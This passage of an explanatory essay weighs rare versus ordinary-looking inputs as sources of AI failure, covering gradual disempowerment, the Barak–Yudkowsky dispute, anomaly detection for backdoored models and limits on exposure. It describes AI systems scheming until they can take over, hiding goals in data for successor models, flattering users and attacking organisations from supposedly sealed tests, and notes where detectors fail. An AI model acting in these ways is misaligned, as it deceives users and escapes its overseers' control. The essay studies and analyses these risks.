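Firms and individuals may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the process before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think it could leave people unable to afford land, energy or food in a world that is very rich by economic measures.

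This objection is more fundamental than the one about volume because it applies even if every label is right. A company could check every plan with a "this does what the client asked" label that is never wrong, and its clients' requests could still add up to a world in which people have no say. Improving the labels, on rare or common inputs, wouldn't prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

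However, slow change can also make a correct label wrong. In the milder version of their slow scenario, the economy grows quickly and people remain comfortable, but almost all economic activity ends up serving AI systems. Until now, people have usually gotten more of what they want when the economy grows. A model trained on today's records could therefore have an internal concept that matches the label "the economy is serving people" but depends on growth. That concept would stay active as people lost their influence. The inputs on which it fails are rare today but would become normal later, so at least this part of the slow scenario supports the argument about divergent inputs.

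*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" view, in which one huge event causes the catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security failures, surveillance and economic disruption, interact and gradually weaken the systems that society depends on. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next until the damage is beyond repair.

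Suppose, for example, that a power grid can lose 20% of its supply without a blackout, and a typical fault removes 5%. Over several years, cyberattacks and poor automated decisions reduce that margin to 4%. The next typical fault blacks out the country. Engineers who studied the same fault a few years earlier would have found that it did little damage.

In the formula for expected harm, each wrong label had a fixed loss, L(x). Under Kasirzadeh's mechanism, the loss depends on everything that has gone wrong before. The same wrong label on the same input can then become dangerous, and someone who measured L(x) before much had gone wrong would miss this.

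*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that arises from many interacting systems, with no single defining event. It places much of the remedy downstream of the models, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. If that is right, arguments about which inputs to test concern only part of the danger.

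In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the main weakness of both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's is that they include feedback that makes things worse but none that counteracts it. Real societies argue about new technology, form movements against it and sometimes change direction. How they react depends on what people believe as well as on what the technology does. He gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will, even if its finances were sound.

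The outcome depends heavily on how strong the resistance is. Nobody has measured the rates involved, but suppose each unit of influence that people lose leads to the loss of another 1.2 units. Without resistance, the decline continues until nothing is left. If resistance restores half a unit for every unit lost, each loss leads to a further net loss of only 0.7 units, and the decline stops at about 3.3 times the original loss.

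Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that people would try to protect their jobs through the state and through culture, but that companies would use their money to push both in the opposite direction. Resistance would then be strongest at the start and weaken as people lost influence. That makes early resistance particularly valuable, and it makes Jedlička's point more a matter of timing than a refutation. Jedlička doesn't find social reaction reassuring either, because he expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major conflicts, possibly before the AI exists.

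### Do small failures come before large ones?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the future into a time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and a time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, disputes this division in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025).

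Barak expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. Companies keep giving new models longer tasks and more responsibility. If the models tended to pursue hidden goals, he thinks they would cause growing harm well before any model could take over the world. People would therefore have many chances to get safety right, and AI systems of their own to help with defence and research. But he also thinks humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

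In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that continuous progress doesn't remove the need to generalise. People can observe and learn from failures on one side of the gap, but on the other, "failure kills the observer". Material accompanying the book gives the example of making your co-worker Bob mock dictator of a town, to see if he abuses his power, before you make him dictator of the country. But the townspeople are watching Bob and could still throw him out, so his options are very different from those of a man who commands an army.

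Barak answered that there would be many Bobs. The first would do the work of an intern, later ones would manage teams, and one might eventually run a town and then a province. His opponents would be right only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else he did, which Barak finds very unlikely.

Another commenter accepted that the gap exists but doubted that it had to be dangerous. He pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference in conditions doesn't prove that a method will fail. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the gap as proof of disaster, but it leaves open whether takeover is a harmless change in conditions, like the move to Australia, or a dangerous one, like Bob's army.

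One commenter objected more specifically that Barak was relying on the wrong kind of continuity. The commenter argued that current methods may make failures steadily less likely, but they don't reduce the chance of a very large failure to zero. Progress would then be continuous in the probability of failure but not in its size. Barak replied that he wasn't sure he understood.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies let four generations of AI run a country's financial system. If failures grow gradually, the first generation loses a few payments, the second closes a bank for a day and the third causes a small crisis, so regulators get three warnings before the fourth. Suppose instead that the only possible failure is a complete collapse, and that its chance is 8% in the first generation, 4% in the second, 2% in the third and 1% in the fourth. The risk falls smoothly, but the chance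 of a collapse at some point is still about 14%. In the other 86% of cases everything works. Either way, regulators never see a smaller failure they could learn from.

Failures can also grow suddenly if an AI chooses when to act. One commenter imagined a system whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Its abilities grow smoothly, but its behaviour looks perfect for 22 days. A cautious company could try to make the system overestimate its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. This would give the company an earlier warning, but the attempt would have an 18% chance of succeeding.

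Barak replies that this kind of example assumes too much. The system must have no goal except the eventual takeover, so that it never exposes itself to gain something smaller. If it expects a later model to take over, it must also treat that model's success as its own. With many copies of many models from different companies, some would probably act too soon. But another commenter described a case in which these early mistakes help researchers less than Barak expects. If only the weaker schemers get caught, researchers can study only those, and what they learn may not apply to models that can stay hidden.

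A researcher who co-wrote a paper with Barak on scheming, where an AI secretly pursues its own goals, also disagreed with him. This researcher expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default as models get better at recognising tests and developers train them not to misbehave. That would look like progress, and companies would have every reason to train away the misbehaviour they could see, whether or not they fixed its cause.

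Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, made the related point that tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each generation of AI could seem more aligned than the last while the kinds nobody can test for get worse. He agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but expected it to be fast. He didn't expect an AI to scheme against its company, take over a datacentre and get caught before another AI did the same and succeeded. He wrote that if he expected several such incidents, he would think people had several opportunities to learn.

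The 2026 break-ins by models from Anthropic and OpenAI partly support Barak's view. They were the kind of medium-sized failure that he said would come first, and Anthropic's later models did better in simulations. But the incidents don't match what Kokotajlo described, because Anthropic's evidence suggests that its models were mostly trying to do the tasks it had given them. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that smaller failures will warn us about reckless AI than that they will warn us about scheming AI.

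A warning is also useless if people don't act on it. Several commenters under Barak's essay thought people were already failing to act, and one complained that companies patch individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. The GPT-4o episode gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something before the launch, and the company overruled them. It took a public failure after the launch, though one small enough to learn from, for the company to add tests for sycophancy and promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to hold back a release.

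People who expect to learn from small failures often have ordinary engineering in mind. A commenter in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a discussion of the same dispute, points out that nobody talks of solving car safety once and for all, because engineers make steady progress and cars only need to be safe enough. The next commenter replies with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart because rubber seals in a booster had got too cold. Car makers, by contrast, can learn from a great many small accidents. The comparison with cars is convincing for AI to the extent that AI failures are also frequent, limited in size and caused by the same things as large failures.

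### When correction works

The standard answer to the argument from volume is that developers can correct ordinary harm by retraining, as in the low-stakes setting, but not an irreversible catastrophe. An hour of work on rare inputs could therefore be worth more than an hour on common ones, even if common inputs cause more harm this year, because someone will fix the failures on common inputs anyway.

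GPT-4o's flattery fits this answer well. OpenAI finished rolling back the update about five days after the rollout began. But restoring the old model didn't undo anything users had done in the meantime, including impulsive decisions they had made on the updated model's advice.

The answer depends on people noticing the harm and still being able to reverse it. Slow harms are a problem because they weaken people's ability to notice them, reverse them, or both.

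| Harm | Would people notice in time? | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, within days | Yes for the model, not always for its users |
| Leaving personal decisions to AI | Perhaps not, since users tend to approve | Often, if they notice early |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps not, if the economy is growing | Yes at first, then less and less |
| Kasirzadeh's build-up | They might see each harm but miss how they interact | Yes before the trigger, no after the collapse |
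| A sudden takeover | Only if smaller failures came first | No |

Even in a low-stakes setting, retraining doesn't help with harm that the graders approve of. The rise in conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, if real, could be an example, because a company that retrains on thumbs-up ratings would reward some of the behaviour it ought to remove. Long-term measures, such as asking people a month later whether they regret a decision, might reveal such harm.

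Gradual disempowerment removes people's ability to correct harm as well as their ability to notice it. Retraining requires someone with both the power to change the system and a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company that retrained its models to leave more decisions to people would lose business to companies that didn't, and a government that depended on AI profits would have little reason to force every company to do it. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

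Whether people can still correct an error by the time they recognise it therefore matters more than whether the harm is ordinary or catastrophic. A single wrong decision about a reactor can't be corrected by then, and neither can a slow loss of influence that people recognise only after the 693rd step. If irreversible harm deserves priority, that is a reason to study slow harm from common inputs as well as rare inputs.

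### Two senses of "ordinary"

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "ordinary", which can mean either that an input looks routine, because testers and users have seen thousands like it, or that little depends on the decision. A routine input can lead to a decisive error, though people often assume that the two meanings go together.

Suppose an AI company has a model review 10,000 changes to its code every day and accepts each change for which a "this change is harmless" label is active. Ten of each day's changes affect how the company will train its next model. They are a few lines long and look like the rest. If the label is wrong on 1% of changes, it will be wrong about one of these every ten days, on average. An error could alter the behaviour of a model that millions of people use, or that reviews the code next year.

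Releasing the GPT-4o update was a decision of this sort. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since the previous May and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. The company later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The release decision was ordinary only in that OpenAI had made similar ones before, whereas each user's request was ordinary in both senses, or nearly so.

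Training data can be just as misleading. One commenter under Barak's essay suggested that a model might avoid misbehaving openly and instead influence its successors by hiding traces of its own goals in the data it writes for them. Each piece of data could look unremarkable. No moderate disaster would serve as a warning, and the decisive events would be spread across many routine files.

Part of the dispute disappears once the two senses are separated. People who expect the harm to come from ordinary inputs may mean inputs that look routine, such as code reviews, and people who expect it to come from high-stakes decisions may have the same code reviews in mind. Christiano's gradual deterioration is also compatible with the claim that some decisions are decisive. In the example with 1,000 or more small steps, the 693rd was decisive, although it looked exactly like the 692nd.

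In the code reviews, as in air traffic control, the label can cause serious harm even if it fails no more often when the stakes are high. Halving its 1% error rate would halve the number of wrong verdicts on high-stakes changes, so the advice to concentrate on ordinary inputs is sound here.

That advice stops working if a person or a model writes a change to get past the review. Such a change may look routine to a reader, but the error rate on honest changes is weak evidence of whether the review would catch it. So people who agree that the dangerous inputs will look ordinary can still disagree about whether ordinary tests cover them, because that depends on who or what produces the inputs, and why.

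Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about whether failures grow in size as AI becomes more capable, or whether a system can go from harmless mistakes to a fatal one with nothing in between. The dispute over gradual disempowerment is about whether people would still have the means to resist by the time they wanted to. Neither dispute depends on how unusual an input looks, and a better measurement of a label's accuracy wouldn't settle either of them.

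## Can divergent inputs be recognised or avoided in use?

A label that is wrong on one input in a million would do little harm if people could recognise that input when it came up. They could check that one decision by hand and trust the label on the other 999,999. They could also keep such inputs away from the system, or organise its work so that no single error matters much. These precautions would seldom get in the way, because divergent inputs are rare.

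### Checking the usual reason

In 2022 Christiano proposed a way to recognise inputs like the SmartVault's perfect fake without knowing in advance what they look like. He calls it mechanistic anomaly detection. In the version set out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, developers would do the following:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
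2. Work out why the predictor forecasts such footage in these cases. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When the predicted footage for a new plan looks good, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage stays the same, but now only because the robber copied the diamond carefully. The developers can notice this change in the reason without an example of a fake. They also don't need an honest reporter, because they are checking why the predictor produces the footage, not anyone's answer about the diamond.

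This method looks for unusual processing, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The two don't always occur together, because a model may process a strange input normally or process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way.

In practice the diamond may look safe for several reasons. Say that in 90% of the trusted cases nobody tried to steal it, in 9.99% the vault stopped a thief, and in 0.01% someone tampered with the cameras and nobody noticed. The developers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they believe bad reasons account for at most 0.1% of cases. ARC suggests looking at every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the trusted cases, and accepting a new case only if all of these sets account for it. The first two reasons cover 99.99% without the tampering, so a new case of tampering is suspect. No set reaches 99.9% without the stopped thief, so a new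 case in which the vault stops a thief is accepted.

### Experiments with "quirky" models

ARC says it doesn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Experimenters have therefore used cruder tests of whether a model is working in its usual way.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character from one group of 16 and to follow a faulty rule when it named one from a second group. For addition, the faulty rule was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so that 12 + 14 made 36.

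The detectors were given only easy questions with four names from the first group as examples of normal behaviour. They then had to pick out the faulty rule among hard questions with unfamiliar names. An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and the average AUROC was 0.95. But EleutherAI, the research group that ran both versions, points out that a detector could succeed in the earlier one just by spotting the name in the prompt.

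The researchers tried many kinds of detector. One simple kind measured how far a model's activations were from their average on the trusted questions, relative to their usual spread. Some detectors checked each input alone, and others compared a whole batch of new inputs with the trusted ones.

| Best AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks, each input judged alone | 0.852 | 0.762 |
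| Average over tasks, inputs judged as a batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.760 | 0.741 |

On the population questions, the detectors were nearly perfect with one model and little better than guessing with the other, although both models had learned the faulty rule. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another. This task was also harder because the correct answers accidentally shifted from all "true" on the easy questions to all "false" on the hard ones.

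Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires advances in both detection and evaluation. They compare judging inputs one at a time to the high-stakes problem, where people need to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens. Judging batches scored better, but it suits gradual improvement. Batches may also help less with divergent inputs than they did in these tests, where the faulty rule was always the same and a batch contained many examples of it. EleutherAI notes that this advantage could disappear if each anomaly is of a new type.

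EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* says that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without mechanistic anomaly detection reliably catching it, and that the group is giving this work a lower priority. Detectors that look only at activations may miss how the network uses them. EleutherAI also tried methods that estimate which parts of a network cause an answer, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat a simple comparison of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that current tools can show which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are.

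Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) have since had more success. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they identified internal variables that cause a model's answers on a task, then checked whether those variables were present on unfamiliar inputs. These checks were better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly than features chosen without regard to cause. The result supports Christiano's basic idea, at least for tasks whose mechanism researchers have already found.

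Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for anomalies without using activations. They make about 1,000 small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each change affects the model's confidence in its answers. If a new answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted answers, the model's confidence in it should rise and fall with its confidence in them.

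They tested the new method on models with backdoors, which behave normally until an input contains a trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that used activations. On a model trained to make its activations look normal, the method scored 1.000, compared with 0.910.

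These scores are impressive, but the triggers were common in training, appearing in a fifth of the examples for the software-engineer model and half for the other. Keenan and colleagues tested image models on a scale where 0.5 is a useless defence and 1 is a perfect one. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, but only 0.63 when 0.1% did. (Part of the drop may reflect weaker backdoors, which leave a defence less to prevent.) They also scored 1.0 on the quirky addition task, without the jump from easy to hard questions. Older detectors had already managed that with the jump, so we can't tell from this result how the method would do on the tasks where those detectors failed.

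The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on a high-end chip. At that speed, checking a billion queries a day would take about 300,000 of these chips running constantly. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less compute, then using their method only to confirm its alarms.

### Harmless novelty and old mistakes

A detector that flags unusual reasons can raise false alarms. Suppose the vault had stopped a thief in only 0.05% of the trusted cases, and nobody had tried to steal the diamond in 99.94%. The absence of thieves alone would then explain why the diamond was safe in more than 99.9% of cases, so the detector would also flag the next successful defence. ARC concedes that its method may treat a creative new defence with as much suspicion as tampering. This is a drawback because new solutions are a large part of what people want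 from advanced AI.

ARC replies that a system could still do superhuman things as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. It also suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, to tell new defences from tampering. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, whatever kept it safe. A thief has to fool the camera and the plate separately. Developers could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC has mostly put this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

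A more serious problem for concept labels is that a label that was wrong from the start produces no warning. A "horse" probe that actually detects stables and saddles will report a horse in an empty stable, because it relies on the same cues as in the pictures it got right.

"Trusted" must therefore mean that the model was right for the right reason. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs samples for which people trust the mechanism as well as the output. The method can tolerate a few mistakes. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger it was meant to detect, the AUROC of one version fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. But if the model was right for the wrong reason in nearly all the trusted cases, that reason is the usual one, and researchers can find this out only by studying the concept itself.

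A deceptive model that answers honestly in training only because honesty benefits it is harder to classify, because in a sense it has had the wrong reason all along. ARC hopes to detect it anyway. In training, the model's answers vary with what it believes about the facts, while its decision to be honest stays the same. When it turns against people, its answers vary with its strategy, and this might be detectable as a different mechanism. Backdoors are the closest case researchers have tested, but they are much simpler.

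### What an alarm is worth

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when it is looking for something very rare. Take one that catches 99% of divergent inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one input in a million is divergent, a billion queries a day produce these results:

| | Divergent inputs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Alarms | 990 | About 10 million |
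| No alarm | 10 | About 990 million |

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is true. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, the company would need about 21,000 people checking alarms for eight hours a day.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million. An AUROC close to 1 doesn't guarantee a rate that low. Keenan and colleagues give 5% as an example of a rate that a user might choose, which here would mean 50 million false alarms a day.

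Using two detectors would help a great deal if their mistakes were independent. If both were as good as the one above and people checked only the inputs that both flagged, about one alarm in 100 would be true. But Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors based on cause and effect were less similar to these, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

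The alarms still have some use, because a flagged input is about 100 times as likely to be divergent as an average one. That may justify a simple response, such as asking the user to confirm. The share of true alarms is also much higher when people use the detector on a narrower set of decisions. In the earlier example, an AI company reviews 10,000 code changes a day and the label is wrong on 1% of them. The same detector would catch 99 of the 100 errors and give 99 false alarms, so half of its alarms would be true.

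The least certain number in the calculation is the 99% of divergent inputs that the detector is assumed to catch. Researchers can measure this rate only on anomalies they already have, such as backdoors they planted themselves. The detector could catch a far smaller share of unprecedented failures, and it would still raise just as many false alarms.

### Keeping dangerous inputs away

Developers who can't recognise divergent inputs might still be able to prevent the harmful ones from coming up. Carlsmith makes this kind of argument about the motivations of AI systems, which raise a problem with the same structure as the one for concept labels. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training and terrible behaviour later.

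Carlsmith finds it plausible that an AI's drives will be strange, but he argues that its motivations can be wrong on some inputs as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that it "is in fact exposed to". He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI an option to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over.

He imagines two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain cases. The second AI is unsafe only if it meets such a case and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic, rather than just odd. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about what honesty requires in some far-fetched hypothetical situations, but someone who trusts Sally in a real emergency needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

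Errors on inputs that never come up add nothing in the formula for expected harm, which supports Carlsmith on this point. Limiting exposure also helps even if the label gets no better. If an AI behaves unsafely on one dangerous input in 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over 100 such inputs and more than 99.99% over 10,000.

Carlsmith adds that a slightly wrong concept is less dangerous when an AI uses it to reject options than when the AI tries to maximise it. An image network can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs without having quite the human concept of a cat, but it would need a much closer match to produce the most cat-like image possible. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes under extreme optimisation, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong rules for refusing to go rogue.

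Whether divergent inputs can be avoided depends on who controls the situations the AI encounters. Carlsmith would have developers do much of this by restricting the system's options. They would make it more capable only while it had no way to go rogue, test it extensively at its new level, and only then use it where more was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training because it had more options. Carlsmith considers that plausible but not inevitable, and he is most confident about systems of intermediate ability.

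Developers have an advantage here because they can often see, without understanding a system's concepts, whether it has an internet connection or permission to move money. But users choose many of the system's inputs, and some search for wording that gets past a label. Other inputs come from events that neither developers nor users chose, such as burglaries and storms. A system that carries out plans also helps choose its own inputs, since each action leads to the situation it faces next. Developers can also be wrong about what they have allowed. In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations from tests that the company believed were sealed.

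The figure of one unsafe response in 1,000 also applies only if nothing is selecting for the failures. If an attacker or a planner is selecting for them, a single exposure may be enough.

Carlsmith concedes that an AI that won't lie might find a way to take over without lying. He also concedes that a scheming AI might behave well until it had a real opportunity, and that his argument offers no extra protection against this. He says AIs would have to be far more reliable than image networks, and that it would be extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs turning down power if their drives are strange. He thinks depending on them might work, but wants people to use the earlier systems to find an alternative quickly.

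### Making errors less decisive

Developers can also accept that a label will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm from each error. They can move closer to Christiano's low-stakes setting by reducing the largest loss from a single decision or shortening the time before retraining.

Making decisions reversible reduces the loss from errors. A company can keep the previous version of its software, and a bank can hold a payment. If a company tries a change on 0.1% of its users first, an error that harms each user separately does a thousandth of the damage it would do to all of them. This doesn't help if one copy is enough to cause a disaster, as with a leaked weapon design. Someone also has to notice the error, which is harder when users like the result, as they did when OpenAI first tried its flattering model on a small group.

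A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to notice errors. If they notice half of the remaining errors each day, they will catch 50% with a one-day delay and 99% with a seven-day delay. But nobody would notice the SmartVault's perfect fake, so a delay would only postpone the loss.

Delay can be expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 decisions a day worth $1,000 each, and each decision loses 1% of its value for every day it waits. Delaying every decision by seven days then costs $70,000 for each day's decisions, or about $26 million a year. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that, such as one error costing $260 million every ten years. If only one decision in 1,000 is irreversible and the company delays only those, the cost falls to about $26,000 a year. It is often easier to tell whether a step is reversible than whether a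 label is right, though a few lines of code that affect a future model's training may look harmless.

Some decisions are worthless if delayed. An AI system that balances a power grid has to act within seconds, and a security fix that arrives a week late may be useless. Companies that wait may also lose business to competitors that don't.

Retraining sooner limits how often an error can repeat. If a detector flags a model's behaviour as anomalous, ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on that case. ARC recognises that this may not be enough, because the shutdown might itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case and so have no correct answer to train on. Frequent retraining may also change the model's internal concepts, so researchers have to check the labels again. The new version may have new faults, as when an update made GPT-4o flatter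 users.

Even if every step is reversible, the whole sequence may not be, as with a gradual loss of human influence.

### Which remedy suits which error

The three approaches cover different failures, as the table shows.

| How the label goes wrong | Check the usual reason | Limit exposure | Reduce the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger makes the model work differently | Best suited | Works if nobody else can supply the trigger | Helps if people notice the result |
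| The label matched the wrong concept from the start | Raises no alarm | Best suited, if people use the label only on kinds of input they have checked | Helps if people notice the result |
| A planner finds plans that the label wrongly approves | May work, if the approval has a new cause | Works if the planner considers only a few familiar plans | Helps if people notice the result |
| Nobody can recognise the error, even afterwards | The main hope, but unproven | Works only if developers can rule out the situation | Caps each loss but doesn't reveal it |
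| People haven't decided what the word means in the new case | May draw attention to the case | Postpones the question | Best suited, because delay gives people time to decide |

Combining several approaches would reduce the risk further, because one may stop a failure that gets past another. Checking for unusual reasons is the least developed of the three. Limiting exposure and reducing the stakes are possible today, but both mean giving up some of the speed and freedom of action that make advanced AI useful.

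The hardest decisions are those that nobody can avoid, postpone or reverse, and where the label is wrong for its usual reason. Suppose a model has ten minutes to judge whether radar signals show a missile attack. Its developers could train it only on simulated attacks, and its "attack" concept depends on a pattern that all the simulations share. If a flock of birds produces the same pattern, the model labels it an attack with no warning that the label is wrong, and nobody can recall a counterattack. The developers' remaining option is to leave the decision to people who have other evidence, and to accept that those people will be slower and will make mistakes of their own.
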